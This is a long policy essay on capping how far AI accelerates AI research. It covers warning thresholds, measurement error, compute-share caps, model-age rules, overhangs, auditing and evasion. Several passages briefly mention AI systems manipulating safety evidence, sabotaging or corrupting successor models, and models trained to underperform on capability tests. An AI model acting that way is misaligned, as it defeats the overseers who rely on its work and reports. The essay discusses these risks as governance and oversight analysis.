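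Epoch AI's results suggest that an evaluator could not reliably avoid the lag by fitting a rising curve to the scores and reading off today's value. For each measure that had accelerated, several differently shaped curves predicted almost as well as the best one, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely. Those curves can differ most in the latest months, which are the months a regulator needs to measure.

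## Choosing the limit and the response to a breach

Any limit on the multiplier needs a number and a decision about what happens when a company exceeds it. In his March 2025 note, Davidson suggests a level of acceleration he considers dangerous, two signs that a company is getting close to it, and the protections the company should have before it continues.

### Davidson's scheme

Davidson would treat AI as very dangerous once it could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020 to 2023. He wants companies to act earlier, when AI has doubled the pace. A company would recognize this point by making as much software progress in 18 months as it used to make in three years. For example, if its training requirements used to halve every year, they would have to fall eightfold in 18 months.

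Such a long period makes it less likely that a lucky streak sets off the warning. AI must also plausibly be the cause, and the company should pause at least temporarily while it finds out whether it is. If AI is very likely the cause, luck is less of a concern, and Davidson accepts one year of progress in six months as enough to set off the warning. He wants companies to measure their progress every two months.

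This warning could fail if a new model suddenly speeds up research a lot, so Davidson adds a second warning sign, based on tests of how much AI research a model can do by itself. A company might give each new model ten research tasks and argue that a model that can't do at least five wouldn't speed up progress much. The tests only have to be easy enough that a model that fails them almost certainly couldn't triple the pace of research, so they don't have to predict the multiplier. When models come close to passing, the company writes harder tests that meet the same standard.

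A model might pass the test even though the company doubts that it would speed up research. The company could then pause, give the model to a few employees, and measure its effect with a survey and a randomized trial. If the company decides to continue, it should review that decision every month for six months and set a new test that would trigger another pause.

When either warning sign appears, the company should pause development unless it has three strong protections. Its security should prevent even a government from stealing its models. It should be able to guarantee that a model with harmful goals cannot corrupt the training of later models. And a responsible outside organisation should have to approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly.

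A company's self-imposed speed limit, based on its present safety procedures, is a separate, lower-priority protection. It would also reassure competitors that the company was not about to race ahead, so they would feel less pressure to rush. Davidson did not suggest a number. When he presented an earlier version of the scheme in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, he had no strong view on the right limit but thought no company was ready for tenfold progress.

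Anthropic would probably have set off the first warning by November 2026. METR estimates that the overall pace has doubled since October 2025. With the half-and-half split used earlier and no change in the growth of computing power, software progress was three times as fast for those 13 months. Adding the five months before that gives (13 × 3) + 5 = 44 months of software progress in 18 months, more than the 36 that Davidson's sign requires. The total would be below 36 if the true ratio were less than about 1.7, which METR considers possible. The calculation also uses Anthropic's earlier pace as the baseline, instead of the pace of 2020 to 2023.

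### Why three

Davidson chose 3 partly because he guesses that reaching it would take AI able to automate more than three quarters of research tasks. The formulas used earlier give a similar figure. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally under a Cobb-Douglas formula, the company's computing power is fixed, and research tasks are strong complements. Tripling the pace of software progress then requires a labour speedup of 9, for which AI must do at least two thirds of the tasks. Doubling the pace requires a labour speedup of 4, for which AI must do at least half.

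So a threefold speedup is good evidence of very capable AI, but a company could have very capable AI without one. With an exponent of −1 and fixed computing power, even full automation would never take the software multiplier above 2, and in his 2023 talk Davidson mentioned a similar view with a ceiling of 2 or 3. If there is such a ceiling, tests of what AI can do by itself would still give a warning, but a rule based only on the multiplier might never apply.

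Davidson also argues from the size of the resulting improvement. He compares an eightfold gain from software in one year to going from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on the same chips. But the eightfold figure depends on the baseline rate of progress. In his talk, he used Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms were improving about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate a multiplier of 3 means about a 16-fold improvement in a year.

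The world also coped with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Davidson replies that a step of that size is much scarier when it starts from AI that is already extremely capable. This is a good reply, but it means the danger depends on the starting point as well as the speed, so a threefold speedup would have been less dangerous in 2023 than it is now.

His remaining reason is that progress may become much faster soon after it has tripled. This is a good reason to act at 2, provided that the warning comes before the multiplier reaches 3. If the multiplier rises exponentially from 1, an 18-month average gives that warning in time only if the multiplier takes more than about 14 months to double. The six-month version does so if doubling takes more than about five months. A company should therefore use the six-month version whenever AI is clearly the cause.

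### Starting from the safeguards

A drafter could instead work out the limit from the time that safeguards take. If a company must complete certain checks on each model before it builds the next one, then:

highest safe multiplier = months of baseline progress per model ÷ months the checks take

Suppose each model is six months of baseline progress ahead of the last. Safety tests take two months, outside approval takes three, and the company can do both at once. The checks therefore take three months, so the limit is 6 ÷ 3 = 2. Faster tests would not change the limit, because approval would still take three months, but cutting approval to two months would raise it to 3. If approval could begin only after the tests had finished, the checks would take five months and the limit would be 1.2.

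This ties the limit to something people can measure and improve, and it is close to what Davidson asks companies to do when they set their own speed limits. It works only for safeguards that people repeat for every model. A vaccine stockpile takes the same time to build however many models appear, so the limit has to delay the danger for at least that long.

Companies have not yet tied limits to these measurements. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic publishes figures on its staff's productivity and its ability to oversee AI agents, but has not proposed values that would trigger limits.

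### Allowing for measurement error

Suppose that the errors in estimates of the multiplier follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. About two thirds of estimates then fall between the true value divided by 1.5 and the true value times 1.5. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic suggests that this much error is realistic.

The chance that an estimate exceeds a given line is:

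chance = Φ(ln(true multiplier ÷ line) ÷ ln 1.5)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the mean plus z standard deviations. With the line at 2, a company whose true multiplier is 1.5 has a 24% chance, Φ(−0.71), of being estimated above the line. For one whose true multiplier is 3, the chance is 84%, Φ(1), so the regulator misses it 16% of the time. The table gives the chance of exceeding each of three possible lines.

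| True multiplier | Estimate above 1.5 | Estimate above 2 | Estimate above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 24% | 4% |
| 2 | 76% | 50% | 16% |
| 3 | 96% | 84% | 50% |

A regulator that wants to keep companies below a speedup of 2, but acts only when its estimate is above 2, will miss half of the companies that are exactly at the limit. Lowering the threshold for action to 1.5 catches three quarters of them, but it also flags one in six of the companies that get no speedup from AI.

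The estimate at which the regulator should act depends on how harmful a missed breach is compared with a false alarm. If a missed breach does four times as much harm, the regulator should act once the chance of a breach reaches one in five. With a limit of 2 and no other information about the company, the chance reaches that level when the estimated speedup is about 1.4.

A rule could set several limits with different responses, since acting on a breach doesn't have to mean stopping research. In its policy, Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding protections. For example, an estimate above 1.5 might require more frequent measurement and an outside inspection, one above 2 might require the company to slow down, and one above 3 might require it to stop. A company whose true value is 3 would then have only a 4%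 chance of avoiding every response, and the chance of having to stop would also be only 4% for a company whose true value is 1.5.

Frequent measurement makes a false alarm more likely. If a company whose true value was 1.5 measured its progress every two months, and the errors were independent, it would have an 81% chance of at least one estimate above 2 within a year. The real chance would be lower because consecutive estimates share much of their data. A rule could require a second estimate, made with different data, before any costly response.

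### Combining several estimates

Combining several estimates would reduce both kinds of mistake. An evaluator could convert the results from time logs, experiments, surveys and the pace of capabilities into the same kind of multiplier and take their geometric mean. If the four estimates were independent, the typical error would fall from a factor of 1.5 to about 1.22. With a limit of 2, the chance of flagging a company whose true multiplier is 1.5 would fall from 24% to 8%, and the chance of missing one whose true multiplier is 3 would fall from 16% to 2%.

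The four estimates aren't independent, though. Those based on time logs and surveys both depend on an assumption about how much extra labour speeds up progress, so if it is wrong, both will be wrong in the same direction. An estimate based on the pace of capabilities may depend on researchers' opinions about how much of the speedup AI caused. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, combining four estimates reduces the typical error only to a factor of about 1.38. The chance of a false alarm is then 18%, and the chance of a miss is 10%. Even a hundred such estimates would leave a typical error of a factor of about 1.33, so adding one new method with different weaknesses helps more than adding several surveys.

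Counting how many estimates exceed the line would be simpler but can work badly. If one of the four is enough for a breach, a company at 1.5 gets flagged 66% of the time, even when the errors are independent. If all four must exceed the line, a company at 3 goes unflagged half the time.

When the estimates disagree widely, the evaluator should find out why before averaging them. If time logs imply a multiplier of 1.2 and the pace of capability gains implies 3, the logs may omit work done by AI agents, or the evaluator may have credited AI with a new training method that people invented.

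### Who has to prove it

With errors this large, the burden of proof matters more than the choice between 2 and 3. Suppose the limit is 2, the rule requires 95% confidence, and the typical error is a factor of 1.5. If the company must prove it is below the limit, it needs an estimate under about 1.03, which hardly any company that uses AI could achieve. If the regulator must prove a breach, it needs an estimate above about 3.9. Reducing the typical error to a factor of 1.38 only moves these thresholds to about 1.2 and 3.4.

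There is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the company, because it has the logs, the chips and the internal models. Better measurements would then let it work closer to the limit. If the burden is on the regulator, the company benefits from keeping poor records. But requiring near-certainty from the company would turn a cap of 2 into something close to a ban on AI help.

Once a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely. It says the standard of proof should be very high, because AI systems may by then have done much of the analysis behind the argument and could have manipulated the evidence. However, the company itself decides whether it has reached the threshold.

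In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its then-current threshold for AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so the report did not depend on settling whether a model had crossed the threshold.

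A rule could follow the same principle. The company would have to take precautions that impose little burden unless it could show that it was probably well below the limit. The regulator would have to show that a breach was more likely than not before ordering the company to slow down, and would need stronger evidence to order it to stop.

The company should also have to account for the total speedup from all its models. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model's ability to speed up internal research was "in line with current trends". Comparing each model with the trend may help detect a sudden jump, but it would be a poor test of compliance with a cap. If four successive models each made research 20% faster, all four might be in line with the trend, and together they would roughly double the pace (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1).

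### A pause or a standing cap

Davidson's warning signs are one-off triggers. Once a company has the required protections, it can resume development, and the thresholds of 2 and 3 in his scheme no longer restrict it. Only the speed limit and the outside organisation might then stop it from going ten times as fast.

In the earlier example, a danger six years away at the baseline pace stays at least three years away under a standing cap of 2. A company that pauses for six months and then progresses at ten times the baseline pace reaches it after about 13 months. The pause would have to last about 29 months to give people the same three years, and during it safety researchers could study only the models that existed when it began. Under the cap, they could study stronger models as these appeared. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* makes a similar objection to pauses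 and favours several restrictions that change as AI develops.

A false alarm also disrupts a company less under a cap. A company with an estimated speedup of 2.4 would have to slow down by a sixth to get back to 2, while a pause would stop its progress.

But a pause is easier to check, because nobody has to measure exactly how fast the company's research is going. It is also the better response to a specific problem, such as a model that tries to sabotage its successor. The AI Futures Project treats a pause as a stopgap until the government can put better measures in place.

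The Institute for Progress suggests a milder response. After a breach, the government and companies would consider moving researchers and computing power from the riskiest automated research to safety research, society's defences, or helping more people use existing AI. AI might still improve much faster than it does today, so this response would not necessarily bring a company back under a cap of 2.

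The first version of Anthropic's policy, as Williams and Freund describe it, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans for automated research include comprehensive logs of AI development, stronger security and published risk reports. It can still choose to pause, but it is not required to when it reaches the threshold.

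### Raising the limit as safety improves

A fixed limit is simple and hard for companies to negotiate upwards. But it may become needlessly strict if safeguards get faster, or too loose if models become more dangerous. In his 2023 talk, Davidson said that a company's speed limit could increase as it got better at finding and reducing risks. In the earlier example, a company that cut its checks from three months to two would have its limit raised from 2 to 3.

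It is hard to tell whether safeguards have improved, because a company could finish its tests sooner by making them less thorough. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. If a company lets AI make more high-stakes decisions while evaluators find more defects in AI's work, the gap may be growing, and the company's limit should not rise even if its tests have become faster.

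The AI Futures Project proposes a restriction that loosens on a schedule. Companies could use a model for research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. The permitted models would get better over time, whether or not safety research progressed. A model's age is much easier to check than an improvement in oversight, but this rule does not reward a company for making its research safer.

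The safer default for a cap on the multiplier is to keep the limit where it is until an outside evaluator agrees to raise it. Any increase should expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, unless the evaluator renews it, because a new kind of model may make the old tests useless. Letting an increase lapse would also be easier than persuading a company to accept a cut.

### When a rival is less careful

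Davidson would let a company publish a new policy with a higher speed limit, or exceed its existing limit to keep up with a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". Anthropic gives a similar reason for refusing to commit unilaterally to the industry-wide measures. It argues that if careful developers stop and others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

But two companies may each believe the other is less careful, and both may use the exception. Davidson pointed out in his talk that AI companies know roughly how much computing power their rivals have but can't easily see their software progress. A company might therefore speed up in response to a rival that had not sped up.

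The AI Futures Project would let the US slow down first and speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, so the exception for speeding up would not apply immediately.

A company that wants such an exception should have to convince an outside evaluator that its rival is both less careful and close to overtaking it. The evaluator could then raise the company's limit enough for it to keep up with the rival, and lower the limit again when the rival slows down. Without that check, each company would decide for itself when the limit applied.

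## Keeping research below the limit

A company can change its multiplier only indirectly and with a delay, by deciding how many chips its researchers get, which models may help them and what they work on. A rule therefore has to apply to something that the company controls and an outsider can check. Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that if nobody works out a good mechanism now, policymakers will later turn to a flawed one.

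### Moving chips away from research

Under one of the AI Futures Project's options, a company would have to use at least, say, 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. This would be a drastic change for a company like the example in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which uses 66% of its computing power to improve capabilities and about a fifth to serve customers.

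The customer share keeps money coming in, and auditors working inside the company can check it. They would have to watch for the company getting around the limit by training new models on its customers' conversations, or by letting an outside firm generate training data with its models and then buying the data. The AI Futures Project would ban both.

Safety research is harder to check because much of it also makes models more capable. The group proposes making the company publish the results and most of the code from its safety share. A company that used those chips for capability research would then be using its own chips to produce results that also benefit its competitors. But researchers may avoid testing safety methods on the company's best code, since they might have to publish it. The group suggests starting the safety share at about 5%, which would do little harm even if all of it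 went to capabilities, and raising it once the system works.

In the group's model, these shares take effect once AI has fully automated coding. The group assumed that safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of the company's chips would, bringing the total to 10%. It estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, cutting capability research from 66% to 10% of the chips would make the explosion take about 3.7 times as long, so an 18-month explosion would take about five and a half years.

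But that assumes the company never buys more chips. If its stock grows 2.5-fold a year, research is back to its original number of chips about 19 months after its share is cut from 66% to 15%. This may be one reason Larsen and Dean expect a 15% cap from January 2027 to delay an intelligence explosion by only about a year.

Constant shares also add most of the extra time early, which is why the AI Futures Project has reservations about them. Suppose a company would spend ten months on the first stage of an intelligence explosion, five on the second and three on the last. Slowing every stage threefold would add 20, 10 and 6 months, so more than half of the extra time would come in the first stage. Slowing the stages by factors of 2, 3 and 8 would add 10, 10 and 21 months instead. A regulator could aim for this second pattern by raising the minimum shares as measured capabilities grow, and the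 group does want regulators to adjust the shares.

### Capping and taxing research

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Felipe Calero proposes capping the computing power a company may use for research each year. The company could use the rest of its computing power however it chose. Below the cap, it would pay a tax that rises steeply as it uses more for research. The cap is meant for dangers that begin suddenly, and the tax for harms that grow gradually. As better algorithms make each chip-hour more valuable, companies will be willing to pay more tax for it, so the tax will slow them less.

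Calero also limits the size of any single training run, because a company could otherwise put its whole allowance into one run about ten times the usual size. That figure is based on an estimate, for one company in one year, that final training runs use only about a tenth of research computing power. A company could earn a higher research cap by showing that it can manage faster progress safely, which gives it a commercial reason to invest in safety.

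A company might evade the cap by splitting into several companies, each with its own allowance, so the regulator would have to add up the computing power of related companies. The cap also slows only the leaders, which lets others catch up. And a company with limited chips can still use discoveries made elsewhere.

### Keeping new models out of research

The AI Futures Project's model-age rule limits AI labour instead of experiments. Models must wait nine months before they may assist research, so the feedback loop between better AI and faster research can repeat at most once every nine months, however large each improvement is.

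The rule's effect depends on how quickly AI's help is growing. If nine-month-old models would give a multiplier of 1.4 and today's would give 1.5, the rule hardly slows research. If the multiplier has grown from 1.5 to 6 in nine months, the rule cuts the pace by three quarters. In the group's modelling, this rule allows faster progress than the compute shares do at low capability levels, and slower progress at high ones.

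Under the rule, the public may also get a model before the company can use it for research, which gives outsiders an early look at it. And the rule delays the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to be loyal to itself.

However, the rule does not keep the multiplier below any particular number, because the permitted models keep improving. A regulator enforcing a cap of 2 would have to lengthen the wait once nine-month-old models could push the multiplier past it. Auditors would also need to see what newer models were doing and decide whether it counted as research. The nine months should run from a model's latest training, or a company could keep improving an old model.

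In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) judge a cap on research chips about as good as this rule or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because the cap slows research immediately while the waiting period does more in the long run.

### The rebound when a limit ends

A limit at one stage of AI development lets progress build up at the others. Suppose a government bans large training runs for six months while, each year, computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold and algorithms keep improving threefold. When the ban ends, companies could train a model with about 2.7 times as much effective compute as before it. Calero calls this built-up progress an *overhang* and expects capabilities to rise faster than usual after the ban.

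The rebound matters most if it comes during what Calero calls a *critical window*, when preparing for a dangerous ability is most useful because it is close but has not arrived. A short pause years before the window adds no time inside it. If the rebound continues into the window, people have less time to prepare during it than if nobody had paused. Calero therefore wants a slowdown that lasts through the window and that regulators can adjust, since nobody knows exactly when the window begins.

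A growing overhang also makes a limit harder to enforce. Reaching the forbidden capability gets cheaper, so more companies can do it, and each gains more by cheating. Unlike a complete pause, a slowdown that lets capabilities rise gradually relieves some of this pressure. Over several years, slower growth in AI may also shrink the overhang by reducing demand for chips.

A cap on the multiplier creates an overhang of its own. If the cap holds a company to twice the baseline rate of progress when it could reach ten times, lifting the cap makes its progress five times as fast almost immediately. A regulator should therefore raise the cap in steps and examine the resulting models before each increase.

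### Slowing algorithms under Plan A

The most ambitious design is "Plan A" in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario presented as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and their intervention delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two countries would enforce it by moving at least 98.5% of AI chips into data centres that both can audit, and by setting a ceiling on capabilities that they raise together. The plan also slows algorithmic progress by making companies publish all their AI research. A company that cannot keep a discovery to itself has less reason to look for one, and the countries can ban algorithms that seem dangerous. This holds down the software multiplier, so most further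 improvement comes from adding chips.

This creates a large overhang. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Davidson, points out that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate of the effect of more chips, an intelligence explosion that began after the deal collapsed would run about 25 times faster in 2033 and 600 times faster in 2040. A process that would have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033 or a single day in 2040. A country that broke the deal could also start using all the banned algorithms at once.

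Plan A proposes letting each country destroy the other's data centres if the other cheats. Davidson doubts that a government would do this, since the other country would destroy its data centres in return. He leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly, because it is easier to add chips later than to get rid of them. He is not sure this is safer, since models that gain ability from more chips may be easier to understand and control than models that gain it from new algorithms.

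Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan details how governments would see what chips are doing but gives no procedure for deciding what to allow. A limit on the multiplier could be part of that procedure, though the two countries would still have to agree on an estimate of the multiplier.

### What companies would have to disclose

All these measures depend on information that companies now mostly keep private. The Institute for Progress wants them to publish how they divide their computing power, how often people review AI's work, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. It also asks for the ratio of computing power used for AI-designed experiments to that used for human-designed ones, and for a breakdown of what is causing capability gains.

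The Institute would keep these disclosures voluntary and wants legal requirements only for matters such as risk management, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Voluntary disclosure may be enough for research and early warning, but not for enforcing a cap, since a company close to the limit would have the strongest reason to stop publishing. A cap would require compulsory reports, which companies could send confidentially to a regulator where they contain trade secrets.

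The Institute wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write guidelines before any emergency. These would include thresholds of unacceptable risk and plans for moving researchers and chips once a company crosses one. It also wants the center to place staff inside AI companies, with a budget of at least $84 million a year. These plans would respond to risk in general, but a regulator could use a multiplier to trigger the same responses.

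### One quarter above the limit

Suppose a company has an overall cap of 2, and its estimated multiplier rises from 1.6 to 2.3 in a single quarter. If estimates are typically off by a factor of 1.5 and their errors are independent, a company whose pace had not changed would show a rise this large about a quarter of the time. On its own, an estimate of 2.3 means a 63% chance that the true multiplier is above 2. The evaluator should therefore start a second estimate with different data while an auditor looks for the cause.

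The auditor starts with the company's log of computing jobs. Larsen and Dean want each entry to record the chip-hours and details such as who ran the job and which model and data it used. The company then classifies each job as capability work or not, and publishes the totals. The auditor could check four things:

- Do the logged hours, including idle time, add up to all the hours on the company's chips?
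- Do the hours logged as customer service match customers' bills?
- Which models assisted capability research, and when did each finish training?
- In a random sample of jobs labelled as safety or customer service, did any of the output go into training a new model?

Suppose the auditor finds that capability research grew from 60% to 66% of the company's computing power, and that researchers switched to a new internal model. With the half-and-half split used earlier, the two estimates imply software multipliers of 2.2 and 3.6. Under the equal-weight Cobb-Douglas formula, the product of work and experiments equals the square of the software multiplier, so that product rose from 4.8 to 13, or about 2.7-fold. The extra computing power explains only a factor of 1.1, so work must have increased about 2.4-fold, probably because of the new model.

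The company could stop using the new model for capability research or give that research fewer chips. Taking away chips lowers the multiplier because the multiplier compares the company's research speed with what it would be with no AI help and no cut in chips. AI agents run on the same chips as experiments, so a cut may slow the agents too. The table gives the overall multiplier for two cases, one in which the agents keep their speed and one in which all research work slows in proportion to the cut. The true multiplier should lie between the two, because human researchers would not slow down.

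| Change | Overall multiplier if only experiments shrink | Overall multiplier if all research work slows too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Cut capability research from 66% to 55% of chips | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Cut capability research from 66% to 46% of chips | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Return to the previous model, with no cut in chips | 1.7 | not applicable |

Withdrawing the new model from capability research is the better first step. It removes the likely cause, and the company can quickly undo it if the second estimate is low. Researchers could still use the new model for safety work. Calero suggests automatic "circuit-breakers" for cases where officials would act too slowly, and this step would work well as one.

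If the second estimate is also above 2, the company could either keep the new model out of capability research or cut that research to 46% of the company's chips. The regulator has no strong reason to prefer one, because the cap is on the resulting speed-up. The cut would free a fifth of the company's computing power for customers, safety research or society's defences, as the Institute for Progress proposes.

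The auditor can confirm either change within days, but benchmark scores may take months to show that progress has slowed. Until then, the regulator has to rely on the job log, and on the time and experiment records, which should show a slowdown sooner.

### Cheating

The simplest way to break almost any of these rules is to do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Lifland (2026) therefore argues, in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, that even the model-age rule needs audited records of how the company uses its chips.

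Logging alone will not stop a company with a strong reason to cheat. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the fuller online version of their proposal, estimate that extra measures could hold the error to about 6% even for such a company. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported using the 15% limit for capability research might be using 21%, or 1.4 times the limit. The same error matters less under a looser limit. In the worked example, hiding 6% on top of the permitted 46% would raise the multiplier only from 2.0 to about 2.1.

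A company could also label its research as work for customers. Calero would roughly check for this by subtracting the computing power used for customers from the total, but the check fails if the company inflates the customer figure. The limit on single training runs helps because a huge run is hard to disguise as thousands of customers' requests.

Companies might train their models to do badly on tests of research ability. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by briefly training a copy of the model on research tasks, which should bring back the hidden ability. It also thinks auditors could have AI systems search the company's research records for signs that it trained the model to do badly. If penalties were harsh enough, interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to check how a company divides its chips.

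### Rivals abroad

A limit that applies only in the United States could help Chinese companies catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months. But it thinks much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms Americans discovered, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Racing ahead may not preserve the lead, because American companies can't yet stop a determined government from stealing their models. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo favours starting with American rules and then inviting China to match them.

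This reply works only for a while, because the group thinks China could catch up in about a year. A longer slowdown would need an international agreement. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David in Somerville, 2026) reports that the technical tools for checking what another country's data centres are computing are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to check. A shared cap on the multiplier would be even harder to verify, because each side would need the other's research records as well as its chip counts. The US could enforce a domestic cap sooner. The Institute for Progress thinks the threat of legal action may be enough, without any new technology.

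### Limiting risk instead of speed

To prevent catastrophe, a regulator could limit the risk itself. The AI Futures Project considers this the best of its four options if governments can do it competently. Several outside assessors would get the same access as employees and estimate the chance that a company's work over a given period leads to an existential catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and require the average to stay below, for example, 1% a month. Unlike a speed limit, this would reward a company for using a slower but safer kind of model, and would let it go faster if it could show that this was safe.

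The group thinks the United States might achieve its 1% figure acting alone, and it admits that this risk is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow about a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Monthly risks also accumulate. If three companies each run an independent 1% risk every month, the chance of a catastrophe is about 42% after 18 months and 66% after three years. The rule would therefore have to lower the monthly limit as a slowdown got longer, or limit the total risk.

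Risk is harder to measure than the multiplier. Estimates of the multiplier may be off by a factor of 1.5, but companies can compare them with logs and test results. Nobody can check whether the chance of a catastrophe last month was 0.1% or 5%. Companies would press assessors for low risk estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Until assessors have a better record, it makes sense to limit speed by default and tighten the limit based on a risk assessment, or loosen it when the evidence is strong.

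*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) suggests that slowing capability research might reduce risk only slightly more than shifting chips to safety research does. In its economic model, a company divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. The best rule tested that also slowed capability research did at most one percentage point better. If the initial risk is 25%, the same policy cuts it to 14%, again within a point of the best rule.

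But the regulator in Gan's model can delay each capability only until a deadline, which rules out long slowdowns. Safety in the model also comes from knowledge that more computing power can produce, whereas protections that depend on factories or legislatures take time regardless of computing power.
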